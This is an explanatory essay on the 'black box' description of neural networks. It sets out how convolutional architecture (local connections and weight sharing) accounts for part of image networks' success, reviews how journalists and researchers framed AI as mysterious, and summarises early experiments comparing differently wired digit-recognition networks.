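# Is deep learning a black box? How much of the success of convolutional networks comes from their structure

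## What "black box" means and what a convolutional network is

A neural network is a computer program made of many small arithmetic units arranged in layers. Programmers choose how the units connect, and a training process then sets most of the numbers that determine what the program does. Deep learning means building and training networks with many layers.

A convolutional network is a neural network designed mainly for images. Each unit receives input from a small patch of the picture, and units at different places apply the same small set of numbers to their patches. Lindsay (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*, dates the rise of these networks to 2012, when AlexNet, a network with eight layers, far outperformed earlier systems at sorting photographs into a thousand categories. Convolutional networks were the standard image recognisers for years, but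 vision transformers have since replaced them in some uses. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and learns which patches to relate, with far less spatial structure fixed in advance.

People often call neural networks black boxes. In engineering, a black box is a device whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose workings are hidden. Taken literally, the term fits neural networks badly, because anyone who has a copy of one can read every number in it. Greif notes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that concerns about opacity in AI do not always refer to the same problems. For image networks, the phrase covers three questions that have quite different answers.

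### Three questions in one phrase

We know the procedure completely. As Gyges points out in *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, an essay mostly about language models, somebody had to write the code for the network's mathematics, its training rule and its training objective. Anyone with enough patience can read that code.

We mostly cannot say what computation a network's trained weights (its adjustable numbers) carry out. AlexNet has 60 million weights, and no person chose their final values. Researchers end up reverse engineering things they made themselves, as Gyges observes. So far, they have explained only a small part of what large networks do.

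Can we say why the network works on new inputs? A program could store every training image with its label and then fail on the first new photograph, so success on new images needs an explanation of its own. Part of one comes from statistics. LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998), in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, give a rule of thumb for the gap between a system's error on new examples and its error on the training examples:

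E(test) − E(train) ≈ k · (h / P)^α

P is the number of training examples, h is the "effective capacity" of the system (roughly, how wide a range of patterns it could fit), k is a constant, and α is between 0.5 and 1. The gap shrinks with more examples or a lower capacity. A network's wiring affects its capacity, so this rule is a first reason to look for an explanation in the wiring.

Someone can answer one of these questions without being able to answer another. For example, a researcher could explain why a whole class of networks does well on new photographs without knowing what a given unit contributes, just as an engineer can know why arches stand without knowing the load on any particular stone.

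Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes three kinds of transparency in the computer systems scientists depend on: functional transparency (knowing which algorithm a system follows), structural transparency (knowing how the code realises that algorithm) and run transparency (knowing what happened when the program ran on particular hardware with particular data). She adds that a machine learning system involves at least two algorithms, one that guides the learning and one that the system learns. Researchers know how the learning algorithm works, but even in a smaller network, where they could trace every unit's response to an image, they could not say how the learned algorithm produces the classification. Creel therefore counts such networks as lacking functional transparency.

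Creel uses "structural" to refer to code. From here on, it refers to the architecture, the wiring that people fix before training. The architecture determines which units connect to which and which connections must share a value. Creel's scheme also has no separate category for the question about new inputs, which is where looking at the architecture helps most.

### Units, weights and training

A unit takes several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple function. In AlexNet that function is max(0, x), which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The inputs to the first layer are the brightness values of the pixels. Each later layer takes its inputs from the layer before it, and the last layer has one unit for each category. The network's answer is the category whose unit has the highest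 output.

At the start the weights hold random values, and a network in that state is an untrained network. Training repeats a short cycle. The program runs a batch of labelled images through the network (128 at a time for AlexNet) and computes a loss, a number that grows with the mismatch between the outputs and the correct labels. It then works out, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and moves the weight a small step the other way:

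w ← w − ε · ∂E/∂w

E is the loss and ε sets the size of the step. Backpropagation computes all these derivatives efficiently, working from the output layer back towards the input.

Nothing in this cycle refers to edges, shapes, or even the fact that the input is a picture. That information has to come from the training images or the architecture. In a fully connected network, where every unit receives input from every unit in the layer below, the architecture supplies none of it. LeCun and colleagues note that the pixels could be fed to such a network in any order, as long as the order is the same for every image, without affecting the outcome of training.

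### One filter, worked by hand

A convolutional layer is built around filters. A filter, or kernel, is a small grid of weights that applies to a small patch of the image. Take an image three pixels high and eight wide, dark (0) on the left and bright (1) on the right, and a 3-by-3 filter:

```
image                  filter

0 0 1 1 1 1 1 1        -1  0  1
0 0 1 1 1 1 1 1        -1  0  1
0 0 1 1 1 1 1 1        -1  0  1
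```

The filter starts over the three leftmost columns, where each weight is multiplied by the pixel beneath it and the nine products are added. Each row gives (−1 × 0) + (0 × 0) + (1 × 1) = 1, so the total is 3. When the filter moves one pixel to the right, its left column still covers dark pixels and its right column bright ones, so the total is again 3. After one more step, both columns cover bright pixels, the −1s cancel the 1s, and the total is 0. It stays at 0 for the remaining three positions.

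The six totals, 3 3 0 0 0 0, form a feature map, which records how strongly each place in the image matches the filter. This filter responds to vertical edges that run from dark to bright. Any evenly lit area gives 0, however bright it is. An edge from bright to dark gives −3, which max(0, x) turns into 0.

The network has a separate unit at each position of the filter, and two constraints make these units equivalent to a single filter sliding across the input. Locality means that each unit receives input only from a small neighbourhood of the image or of the layer below. Weight sharing means that the same filter applies at every position. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012), which introduced AlexNet, describes each hidden unit as applying the same localised filter to its input. A convolutional network is a network whose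 layers have both properties, although the last few layers are usually fully connected.

Real layers use many filters, each with its own feature map. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters, each covering 11 by 11 pixels in three colours. Filters in the next layer run over these feature maps, so they can respond to combinations of edges, such as corners. The patch of the original picture that affects a unit grows with depth. After two layers of 3-by-3 filters, it measures 5 by 5 pixels.

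Now move the edge in the small image one pixel to the right, and then one pixel further.

| Each row of the image | Feature map | Largest value in each block of three | Largest value overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 3 3 0 0 0 0 | 3 0 | 3 |
| 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 | 0 3 3 0 0 0 | 3 0 | 3 |
| 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 | 0 0 3 3 0 0 | 3 3 | 3 |

Shifting the input image shifts the layer's output, the feature map, by the same amount. This property is called equivariance. Apart from effects at the borders, it holds for any values of the filter's nine weights.

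Invariance means that shifting the input leaves the output unchanged. A recogniser's final output should be close to invariant, because a cat should get the same label whether it is on the left or the right of a photograph. Convolution alone does not provide this. Pooling provides some invariance by replacing each small block of a feature map with the largest or average value in the block. In the table's third column, the first shift leaves the pooled output unchanged, but the next moves the response into a different block and changes the output. Taking the largest value of the entire map, as in the last column, removes all dependence on position in this example, but it also discards all information about where the edge was.

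Networks therefore tend to discard position a little at a time. LeCun and colleagues explain why using the digit seven. To recognise one, it is enough to find the end of a roughly horizontal stroke at the upper left, a corner at the upper right and the end of a roughly vertical stroke lower down. The approximate arrangement of these features matters, but their exact positions vary between people's handwriting, and a system that relied on them would make more mistakes.

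### Counting the weights

The two constraints greatly reduce the number of adjustable weights. A layer that turns a 16-by-16 image into a 16-by-16 output has 256 inputs and 256 output units. If it is fully connected, every output unit has a weight for every pixel, for a total of 256 × 256 = 65,536 weights, leaving out biases. A locally connected layer, which has locality without weight sharing, needs 256 × 9 = 2,304 weights with 3-by-3 fields, if a rim of blank pixels around the image gives the border units full fields too. A convolutional layer with one shared 3-by-3 filter has 9 weights.

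The drop from 65,536 to 2,304 relies on the assumption that the features worth detecting first fit inside small neighbourhoods. This is mostly true of photographs and handwriting, because nearby pixels are strongly correlated and small patches tend to fall into a few types, such as edges and corners. The drop from 2,304 to 9 relies on the assumption that a feature worth detecting in one part of an image is worth detecting everywhere. This is reasonable for holiday photos but less so for passport photos, where the eyes are always in about the same place.

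Neither constraint lets a network compute anything that a fully connected one could not, because a convolutional layer is a fully connected layer in which most weights are fixed at zero and the rest repeat. LeCun and colleagues acknowledge that a large enough fully connected network could learn to tolerate shifts. It would probably end up with many units holding similar weight patterns at different locations, and it would need a very large number of training examples. The architecture provides an inductive bias, which is anything that makes a learning system favour some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well.

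Weight counts for whole networks can mislead, because most of the weights may lie outside the convolutional layers. LeNet-5, the digit recogniser that LeCun and colleagues describe, has 345,308 connections but only 60,000 trainable parameters. Its first two convolutional layers account for about four-fifths of the connections but only 1,672 of the parameters. Nearly all the other parameters are in two later layers, whose units connect to every unit in the layer below. According to *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, each of AlexNet's convolutional layers holds around one per cent of the parameters or less, yet removing any one of them made the results worse.

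AlexNet still had to be trained on shifted images, despite its built-in assumptions. Its 1.2 million training images each supplied roughly 10 bits of constraint, or about 12 million bits in total, for 60 million parameters. The network overfitted, meaning that it matched the training images much better than new ones. One remedy was to train it on randomly positioned crops of each picture and on their mirror images. Weight sharing makes the convolutional layers respond in the same way wherever an object appears, but the fully connected layers above them have separate weights for separate positions, so they have to learn from examples that position is irrelevant to the label.

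### Where the design came from

The arrangement goes back to Hubel and Wiesel's experiments on cats. For *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex* (1962), they recorded from 303 cells while projecting patterns of light onto a screen in front of the anaesthetised animals. They classed 233 cells as simple and 70 as complex. A simple cell had adjacent regions where light raised or suppressed its firing, much like the columns of 1s and −1s in the filter above, and uniform light produced little or no response. Many complex cells also preferred a bar or an edge at a particular angle, but its exact position mattered much less. According to Lindsay, Hubel and Wiesel concluded that a complex cell probably receives input from several simple cells with the same preferred angle and slightly different locations.

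Fukushima (1980), in *Neocognitron*, turned this picture into a working model. The neocognitron alternates layers of S-cells, which detect features, with layers of C-cells. A C-cell responds strongly whenever at least one S-cell in a small area does, so a small shift of the pattern barely changes its response. All the S-cells in one "plane" have the same input weights at different positions. To keep the weights the same during learning, the program finds the S-cell with the strongest response, strengthens its connections, and copies the change to every other cell in the plane. Fukushima admitted that nobody knew whether real nervous systems do this, so weight sharing was more an engineering assumption than a finding about brains. The neocognitron learned without labels. Le Cun, Boser and colleagues (1989), in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, kept the alternating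 layers but trained the connections by backpropagation on labelled digits from postal codes, which gave the convolutional network essentially its modern form.

### The structural claim, and how to test it

LeCun and colleagues hold that no learning technique can succeed without some prior knowledge of the task, and that tailoring the architecture is a good way to supply it. Convolutional networks, they write, "incorporate knowledge about the invariances" of two-dimensional shapes through local connections and constraints on the weights. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the paper that introduced AlexNet, makes the same argument for photographs. It argues that even a million images cannot fully specify the problem of recognising objects, so the model needs prior knowledge to make up for the missing data. Convolutional networks supply it through "strong and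 mostly correct assumptions about the nature of images", namely that the statistics of an image are much the same all over it and that pixels depend mainly on their neighbours. AlexNet's designers expected convolutional networks to be easier to train than fully connected ones, but thought their best performance in theory was, if anything, slightly worse.

Both groups put at least as much emphasis on learning. The main message of the 1998 paper is that better recognisers come from relying more on automatic learning and less on hand-designed rules. The prologue to the 2017 reprint of the AlexNet paper describes how a leading conference once rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators on the grounds that a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system. The prologue argues that, with enough data and computation, "learning beats programming" for complicated tasks.

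If all nine weights in the edge filter are changed to 1/9, the layer averages each patch, which blurs the image instead of detecting edges. The layer is still equivariant, because equivariance depends on weight sharing and not on the values of the weights. A structural explanation of a network's success relies only on properties like this, which come from the architecture and hold whatever values the weights take in training. Learned knowledge is what the network can do only because of the weights it acquired from data. A person chose the edge filter's values of −1, 0 and 1 by hand, whereas AlexNet's values had to be found by training, for 96 filters in the first layer alone.

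Experiments can separate the effects of architecture and learning by changing one and holding the other fixed. Suppose researchers train a convolutional, a locally connected and a fully connected network on the same images by the same rule. If the convolutional network does better on new images, the difference comes from the architecture, provided the networks are otherwise comparable in size and tuning. This comparison cannot show how much the architecture would achieve by itself, since all three networks have learned from data. To measure that, researchers can test an untrained convolutional network with random weights. Its performance then doesn't depend on learning, but training even one final layer to produce the answers reintroduces some.

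## How journalists and researchers came to describe neural networks as mysterious

*Looking inside the black box* (Attar, Buresch and colleagues, 2025) traces the phrase "black box" to the Second World War. British physicists had built a new magnetron, a component for powerful radar sets, and sent it to the United States in a sealed black metal box to keep it secret. The mathematician Norbert Wiener later gave the phrase a technical meaning. In a 1961 definition quoted by Sudmann (2018) in *On the Media-political Dimension of Artificial Intelligence*, Wiener describes an apparatus that performs a definite operation, though we may know nothing of "the structure by which this operation is performed".

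By that definition, a neural network is close to the opposite of a black box, though people kept calling it one. Its engineers know its structure completely, because they chose it, but have trouble describing its operation.

### Two influential articles

*Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* (Castelvecchi, 2016), a *Nature* article reprinted by *Scientific American*, begins in 1991, when Dean Pomerleau, a robotics graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was teaching a neural network to steer a military Humvee. On each trip he drove for a few minutes while the program recorded the camera's view and his steering, then let the program take over. This went well until the Humvee came to a bridge and swerved to one side, and Pomerleau had to grab the wheel.

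Back in the laboratory, he tried to work out what had gone wrong. The network had stored what it learned across its connections in a form he couldn't read, so he showed it many different pictures and watched how it responded. Eventually he found that it had been using the grass along the roadside to judge the road's direction, and that the appearance of the bridge had made it fail.

Of the three things "black box" can refer to (the procedure, the trained weights or success on new inputs), Pomerleau was puzzled by the weights. He understood the procedure because he had written the program himself. Knowing the wiring better would not have helped, because the same wiring, trained on roads without grass, would have had to steer by something else. He found his answer by treating the network as Wiener's kind of black box, varying the input and watching the output.

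Most of Castelvecchi's other examples also concern trained weights. Pierre Baldi, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Irvine, compares a network's memory to the brain's memory of a phone number, which is probably spread across many synapses rather than stored in order. Andrea Vedaldi of Oxford imagines a network trained on old mammograms that flags an apparently healthy woman because of some marker no doctor knows about. Even if the prediction were very accurate, she would have to decide about surgery without knowing what the risk factor was. Jeff Clune, then at the University of Wyoming, says of the networks people build that "we are no closer to understanding them than we are a human brain".

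In 2014 Clune's team showed that networks give confident-looking answers to images that people see as noise or abstract patterns. A network might label wiggly lines a starfish, or black and yellow stripes a school bus. The same patterns also fooled networks trained on different sets of images. That suggests a common cause, which could be the architecture, the training method or some regularity that all collections of photographs share. Castelvecchi doesn't try to distinguish between these possibilities.

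He says little about the architecture. He writes that each unit distributes its information to "some or all of the units in the next layer". For a convolutional network, the word "some" covers the local connections, but he doesn't mention weight sharing. Yet he credits the network that Geoffrey Hinton's team entered in a 2012 image competition with setting off the first attempts to look inside, and that network, AlexNet, is convolutional.

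Six months later, MIT Technology Review published *The Dark Secret at the Heart of AI* (Knight, 2017), which made a stronger claim in its subtitle: "No one really knows how the most advanced algorithms do what they do." Knight's opening example is an experimental car from the chip maker Nvidia that had learned to drive by watching a person. Sensor data went straight into a large neural network. It wasn't clear how the network reached its decisions, and Knight writes of the car's "mysterious mind".

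Another of Knight's examples is Deep Patient, a program that researchers at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York trained on the records of about 700,000 people. The records held hundreds of variables, such as test results and doctor visits. Knight reports that the program was very good at predicting disease from new records. It did surprisingly well even on schizophrenia, which doctors find very hard to predict. Joel Dudley, who led the project, could not explain how it did this.

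The car and Deep Patient are again cases of unreadable weights, but Dudley's puzzle is also partly about patients. He wanted to know what in a hospital record comes before schizophrenia, and doctors couldn't have told him that even before the network existed. Deep Patient worked on patient records, not photographs, so the assumptions that suit convolutional networks to images don't help explain it. Knight's subtitle goes well beyond his examples because, read literally, it also covers the procedure, which engineers know in full.

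Several experts in these articles want a narrower explanation, the reason for a single decision. Tommi Jaakkola, a computer scientist at MIT, told Knight that nobody should simply rely on a "black box" method for an investment, a diagnosis or a military decision. In Bleicher's 2017 article for Scientific American, the roboticist Alan Winfield says that after a serious accident involving a driverless car, it would not be acceptable to tell a judge that nobody understands why the car did what it did. Describing a network's architecture can't explain a single decision, because the architecture is the same whether or not the car crashes and whether or not the program flags a patient.

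When people passed on Knight's article, "unknown" could become "unknowable". Big Medium's *The Dark Secret at the Heart of AI*, a short post recommending the article, describes it as being about "the unknowable logic of our most sophisticated algorithms". A futurist's website posted the line *There's a big problem with AI* with a different passage from the article, in which Knight writes that people had never before built machines that operate in ways their creators don't understand. In October 2018, Peterson (2018) told other journalists in *Why Journalists Need To Understand Artificial Intelligence* that AI "is truly a black box", without distinguishing between kinds of system or kinds of ignorance.

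### Where the language came from

Some researchers also used this vocabulary. In the World Economic Forum's *Asking computers to explain their decisions* (2016), Byron Wallace, a computer scientist at Northeastern University who worked on such models, says a big drawback of deep learning for language is that the models are "often black boxes".

*Enchanted Determinism* (Campolo and Crawford, 2020) collects many more examples, a good number of them from leading researchers. It starts with the comparison of AI to alchemy, which the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made in 1965 to discredit AI. Half a century later, Ali Rahimi of Google made the same comparison about his own field, and the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton held an event called "Deep Learning: Alchemy or Science?"

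They first analyse a remark by Stuart Russell, a prominent computer scientist, from an interview published in 2018. Russell says researchers are just beginning to get some theoretical understanding of when and why deep learning works, but that to a large extent "it's still a kind of magic". He says real-world images seem to have some property that makes it relatively easy for a deep network to learn a good predictor from them, and so do sound and speech, but why this happens is "anyone's guess".

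Russell is talking about success on new inputs. Despite the word "magic," he usefully divides the problem into a property of the data and a property of the network that happens to fit it. For images, the designers of convolutional networks had long since proposed a candidate for each, with locality and weight sharing matched to the regularities of photographs. "Anyone's guess" therefore understates what people already had for images, which was a serious hypothesis and a worked-out design based on it, although nobody could tell from the design alone how much of the success it accounted for. Russell was also speaking of deep networks in general, and an explanation based on convolution would cover only some of them.

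In the other quotations, similar words describe different kinds of ignorance. Pedro Domingos wrote in 2012 that successful machine learning takes a good deal of "black art", meaning know-how that is hard to find in textbooks. François Chollet's "folklore and magic spells" are the ad hoc adjustments people make to learning algorithms. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, compared the program AlphaZero to a chess-playing alien because he found the style of play it had learned strange. Only some of the quotations are about architecture, including one from a 2017 paper by Raghu and colleagues, who write that researchers still do not understand how and why neural network architectures achieve their successes.

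A reader who sees all of these descriptions in one newspaper article will probably take them as the same admission. But not knowing why a method works is different from not knowing what the method is, and "magic" can describe either.

Campolo and Crawford use the term "enchanted determinism" for talk that presents deep learning as magical and beyond present science, yet accurate enough to reveal people's identities, emotions and character. They contrast it with the sociologist Max Weber's idea of disenchantment, the modern belief that we can in principle master everything by calculation. Deep learning consists entirely of calculation, they point out, yet its own experts speak of it as a mystery. They argue that presenting the systems as both mysterious and accurate protects the people who build and sell them, who can take credit for the accuracy and then say they could not have known about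 the harm.

Their main example of such harm is a 2018 study by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University. Wang and Kosinski used the network VGG-Face to turn each face in photographs from a dating website into 4,096 scores, and a standard statistical model to guess sexual orientation from the scores. The guesses were right 81% of the time for men and 71% for women, compared with 61% and 54% for human judges. Wang and Kosinski concluded that faces contain more information about sexual orientation than the human brain can perceive or interpret, and suggested that a disputed theory about hormones before birth might explain the link.

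Campolo and Crawford object that the accuracy figures have replaced a causal explanation. The Humvee example supports their objection, because its network also steered well for a while but turned out to be relying on grass.

The essay shows that eminent people talked this way, but not how common such talk was, because Campolo and Crawford chose the quotations and did not count anything. To explain face recognition, they describe a researcher training a convolutional network "with few a priori assumptions". That is true in the sense that nobody writes down what a nose looks like, but AlexNet's designers chose a convolutional network because it makes strong assumptions about images. Although Campolo and Crawford criticize the magical image, they leave out these assumptions, as Castelvecchi did.

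### What studies of press texts have measured

Attar and colleagues studied how the German-language press uses the phrase "black box". They searched a press database for articles from 2020 to 2022 that contained the phrase in any spelling, and found 5,264. From these they randomly selected eight for each month, which gave 288 articles from 126 publications, mostly German, Austrian and Swiss. They read each selected article and recorded what the phrase referred to, which ideas came with it and whether the surrounding text was positive, neutral or negative.

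AI was only the fourth most common subject, with 43 uses, behind finance and business with 90, transport with 58 (mostly flight recorders and similar devices in cars) and politics with 45. Journalists also applied "black box" to puberty, household waste and Vladimir Putin. Attar and colleagues judged 33 of the AI uses to be negative, 16 neutral and 5 positive, counting 11 in two categories. Traceability was the idea that most often accompanied the AI uses, usually as a demand that people be able to follow how a system reached its decision. Lack of knowledge and opacity came next.

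The study does measure opacity, and its results for the AI uses are what one would expect after reading Castelvecchi and Knight. The demand for traceability is the same demand for reasons that Jaakkola and Winfield make.

Uses of "black box" outside AI may matter just as much. In business and politics, the phrase often describes something that somebody keeps shut on purpose. One of the articles describes KPMG auditors who could not get the documents they needed to check revenue figures at Wirecard, a German payments company. A reader who knows the phrase from that story may well suspect concealment in neural networks too, although nobody is hiding a network's weights from its own engineers. AI has also influenced how people use the phrase elsewhere. By 2022, a Swiss newspaper could explain the opacity of the country's highest court by comparing it to a more familiar black box, social media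 algorithms, whose logic even their programmers no longer fully grasp.

The study has limits, some of which the researchers point out. The sample is small, and the database holds many business titles, which may be why finance comes first. The coders reached agreement by discussion and did not test how often they would have agreed independently. Because every article had to contain the phrase, the study can't show what share of all reporting on AI describes it as a black box.

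Larger studies exist, but they measure other things. In *Tracing the Legitimacy of Artificial Intelligence*, Korneeva and Salge (2022) studied whether society was coming to accept AI. They collected 2,543 New York Times articles from 1980 to 2020 that used terms such as "artificial intelligence" or "neural network" at least twice. A computer then counted the words in each article that appear in standard lists of positive and negative terms. On average, 5.2% of the words were positive and 2.3% were negative. These proportions changed little over the forty years, but the number of articles grew, and about 80% of them date from 2015 or later.

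Word lists of this kind can't detect whether an article presents AI as mysterious. The positive list includes words beginning with "brillian", so a sentence about a brilliant program that nobody can explain still earns a point for "brilliant". The study shows that the newspaper's language about AI was mostly favourable, but the same language could also have made AI seem very mysterious. Campolo and Crawford would expect praise and mystification to go together.

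Between January 2010 and May 2021, The New York Times, The Guardian, Wired and Gizmodo ran 3,098 articles on AI. Grouped by their characteristic words, the articles cover 14 subjects, including health care, self-driving vehicles, games and government regulation. More than half mention at least one of four dangers: biased data, surveillance, cyber-crime or cyber-war, and disinformation. Biased data comes up most often, and the coverage grew more critical over the decade. Opacity is not among the 14 subjects or the four dangers, so an article on a biased hiring program is counted the same way whether or not the journalist called the program inscrutable.

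In *An Alien in the Newsroom*, Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024) study what they call AI anxiety, the feeling that news coverage conveys when it presents AI as a sort of alien that is autonomous, opaque and independent of humans. They analyzed 1,682 headlines from ten European and American newspapers, published in the six months before and the six months after the launch of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. For each headline they recorded features such as whether AI was the grammatical subject, whether it took a verb normally used for people, whether the headline had a question mark, and how many people and places it named. They then combined nine features into one score using principal component analysis, which condenses many related measurements into a few.

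The score rose by 10.59% after the launch. It rose by 61.41% in regional papers and fell by 6.82% in national ones. Papers whose AI coverage had grown most suddenly tended to show larger increases, and Sanguinetti and Palomo think newsrooms with little experience of the subject were less able to write about it soberly.

The study's definition of anxiety includes opacity, but its score doesn't count words about opacity. The nearest feature is a count of words about the future or uncertainty. A New York Times headline from the sample, "Generative A.I. Is Here. Who Should Control It?", has AI as a subject and ends in a question mark, but it isn't about whether anyone understands the technology. The result is good evidence that headlines made AI sound more like an independent agent, but weak evidence that they made it sound more mysterious.

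Research from 2025 and 2026 has mostly examined hype and social effects. Vicsek and colleagues (2026), in *Disappointment or hype*, analyse 208 articles from three leading American newspapers in the year before generative AI became popular. Lee and Park (2026), in *Framing Generative AI*, examine which effects of generative AI The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal discuss and whom they hold responsible for its ethical problems. *Artificial Intelligence in 2024* (2025), a Virginia Tech thesis, sorts 300 articles into eight themes, including boom or bubble, misinformation, regulation and jobs. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises a comparison of newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023, which found the reporting more critical than scholars had assumed. A newspaper can be critical of AI companies and still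 treat their products as incomprehensible.

Deciding whether neural networks are black boxes takes evidence about the networks themselves. Even a perfect count of how often journalists use the phrase would not settle the question, because their choice of words doesn't change how hard a trained network's weights are to read.

### Replies to the black-box description

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, rejected the phrase "black box" in 1976. They wrote that people design machines and programs, and that "we can open them up and look inside". At the time, most AI programs consisted of rules written by hand. Sudmann, who opens his essay with their remark, thinks a similar point still applies to deep learning. Dudley had said that researchers can build programs like Deep Patient but "don't know how they work". Sudmann finds that somewhat misleading, because the mathematics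 is fairly straightforward and amounts to an advanced form of statistics.

For any image, a patient person could write out every multiplication and addition that leads to the network's answer, so it is wrong to say that a network's decision is impossible to trace "even in principle". Like a national tax code, the result would be hard to understand because it contains a great deal and nobody designed it to be easy to read. People want an explanation in ordinary words that is short enough to hold in mind, and there may be no such explanation that also keeps all the detail.

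This is a sound reply to anyone who thinks the procedure is secret, but it is less help to someone who wants to know what the weights compute. Pomerleau could have read every number in his network and found none labeled "grass". Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable* fairly says that we can know everything about what networks are doing, since they are just computer programs, and still discern very little about how or why they do it.

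Peter Bruce, who teaches data science, complains instead that people explain the subject badly. In *A Deep Dive into Deep Learning*, a 2019 essay for Scientific American's blog network, he describes years of looking for a clear account of how a network gets from pixels to features such as eyes. Most accounts showed columns of circles joined by lines but were vague about that step. Bruce writes that he then attended a workshop and "learned about convolutions".

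A calculation much like the edge filter in the previous section cleared things up for him, and he carries it out on the line of a man's chin in an old drawing. He could then see how layers of filters might build up from lines to corners and circles, and later perhaps to eyes.

Bruce's experience is only one person's, but it fits the articles above, which barely mention the architecture of the networks they describe. Networks seemed mysterious to readers in 2016 and 2017 partly because the articles left out information that a page on filters would have supplied.

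Bruce's essay doesn't dispel all of the mystery, though. He explains that the network keeps the filters that lead to successful classifications, which is correct but leaves the rest of the explanation to training. He also grants that the higher-level features become abstract, so one can't necessarily look into a deep network and find an eye. A reader of his essay will understand how a filter works and why stacking filters is sensible, but not what a particular trained network has learned or how much worse it would have done with different wiring.

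*Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work* (2023), a forum post about language models like ChatGPT, argues that the public hears too little about how mysterious these models are. Its author grants that researchers understand the training process and the architectures, but says they don't know which algorithms the trained models carry out, apart from a few insights that took great effort to extract. The author believes most people still think a programmer wrote and understands every one of an AI's abilities. The post recommends telling them that "Powerful AIs Are Black Boxes", partly because doing so could win support for regulation.

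Bruce and this author hardly disagree on the facts. Bruce explains an architecture and concedes that the learned features may be unreadable. This author accepts that the architecture is understood but emphasizes the unreadable features. They disagree about which point people need to hear. However, the post's slogan, like Knight's subtitle, leaves out what is understood. Someone who hears only that AIs are black boxes can't tell that researchers know the wiring and the training rule exactly.

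Several commenters on the post thought its wording was overstated. One pointed out that "we have no idea how it works" would apply equally to most medicines and to ordinary plant varieties, whose breeders also can't explain their behavior in detail. Another mentioned the weather and rocket exhaust, which nobody can reduce to a few labelled causes but which engineers predict or control well enough to fly planes. The same commenter argued that people can steer a model quite predictably through its training data, even if they can't edit the finished weights. The author replied that people feel safe with AI largely because they take it for ordinary software, so hearing that it is as chaotic as the weather would hardly reassure them.

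The author admits having no hard data about what the public believes. Some commenters said the people they talk to are regularly surprised to hear that nobody knows how these systems work. Others said many people have no clear idea what software is, and treat a computer or a microwave as a magic box that an expert has to fix. If that surprise is common, years of articles about black boxes had not reached much of the public by 2023.

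Studies of press texts can't settle this, because they examine what journalists wrote and not what readers took from it. Sanguinetti and Palomo list the audience among the things their work leaves out. Obozintsev's thesis begins with a small analysis of newspapers and cable news, then tests how ways of presenting AI, such as "social progress" and "Pandora's box", affect people's opinions of it. Those opinions differ from beliefs about whether anyone understands AI, which researchers would have to ask about directly in a survey.

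## Training different architectures on the same images

Crediting a convolutional network's success to its architecture might mean that a network without locality and weight sharing can't do the task at all, or only that it needs more training images or more computation. Researchers have tested these claims by training differently wired networks on the same images. The evidence that networks without this structure need more images or computation is much better than the evidence that they can't do the task.

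### Five networks and 320 training images

Yann LeCun, then at AT&T Bell Laboratories, made an early comparison of this kind in 1989, using five networks. He started with 120 digits drawn with a mouse, twelve of each, and placed every drawing at four neighbouring horizontal positions in a 16-by-16 grid to make 480 images. He trained the networks on 320 of these images, chosen at random, and tested them on the other 160. All five learned to classify the training images perfectly, but their results on the test images differed greatly.

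| Network | Hidden layers | Connections | Free weights | Correct on test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net-1 | none | 2,570 | 2,570 | 80.0% |
| Net-2 | one, fully connected | 3,214 | 3,214 | 87.0% |
| Net-3 | two, both local | 1,226 | 1,226 | 88.5% |
| Net-4 | two, both local, the first with shared weights | 2,266 | 1,132 | 94.0% |
| Net-5 | two, both local, both with shared weights | 5,194 | 1,060 | 98.4% |

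Net-2 got about 21 of the 160 test images wrong, and Net-5 got two or three wrong. LeCun took the results as evidence that a network does better on new images when it has fewer free weights. In their paper on postal digits, he and his colleagues again advised reducing the number of free weights, but without taking away too much of the network's computing power. *Learning and Generalization in Layered Neural Networks* (1988) had similarly reported that, on an artificial problem, restricting the patch of input each intermediate unit received made networks do systematically better on new examples.

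The number of weights only loosely explains the results in the table, though. Net-3 has over 60% fewer weights than Net-2 but scores only 1.5 percentage points higher, a difference of two or three test images that could easily be luck. Net-5 has only 14% fewer weights than Net-3 but scores ten points higher. Of the changes between the networks, weight sharing probably helped the most.

The networks also differ in their number of hidden units. Net-2 has 12, while Nets 3, 4 and 5 have 80, 144 and 192. The final layer receives input from 16 units in Net-4 and from 64 in Net-5. None of the five is a fully connected network with two hidden layers, so the table doesn't show how much of the improvement over Net-2 came from the extra layer.

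The images also favoured weight sharing. With a random split, about 97% of the test images should have had the same drawing in the training set, shifted one to three pixels to the side. The test therefore largely measured how well a network recognised a familiar drawing in a slightly different place, which weight sharing helps with.

### The same question with 35,200 digits

In the postal-digit paper, Le Cun and colleagues wrote that a fully connected network powerful enough for the task would have far too many parameters to do well on new digits. They reported results only for their convolutional network, but the next paper in the same conference volume reported results for both kinds of network.

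Martin and Pittman, in *Recognizing Hand-Printed Letters and Digits*, used 40,000 digits scanned from bank checks. They held back 4,000 for testing and trained networks on sets of 100 to 35,200. Their fully connected network had 62,210 free parameters (weights and biases). In a second network, each unit in the first hidden layer received input from a patch of 5 by 8 pixels. This network had 77,250 parameters, more than the fully connected one, because its second hidden layer was large and still fully connected. The third network had local connections and shared weights in both hidden layers, and only 4,857 parameters.

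The three networks did about equally well. Local connections and shared weights improved results slightly, and only with relatively small training sets. The same was true for hand-printed capital letters. Changing the number of hidden units also made little difference, even though one series of digit networks ranged from 18,560 to 142,103 parameters.

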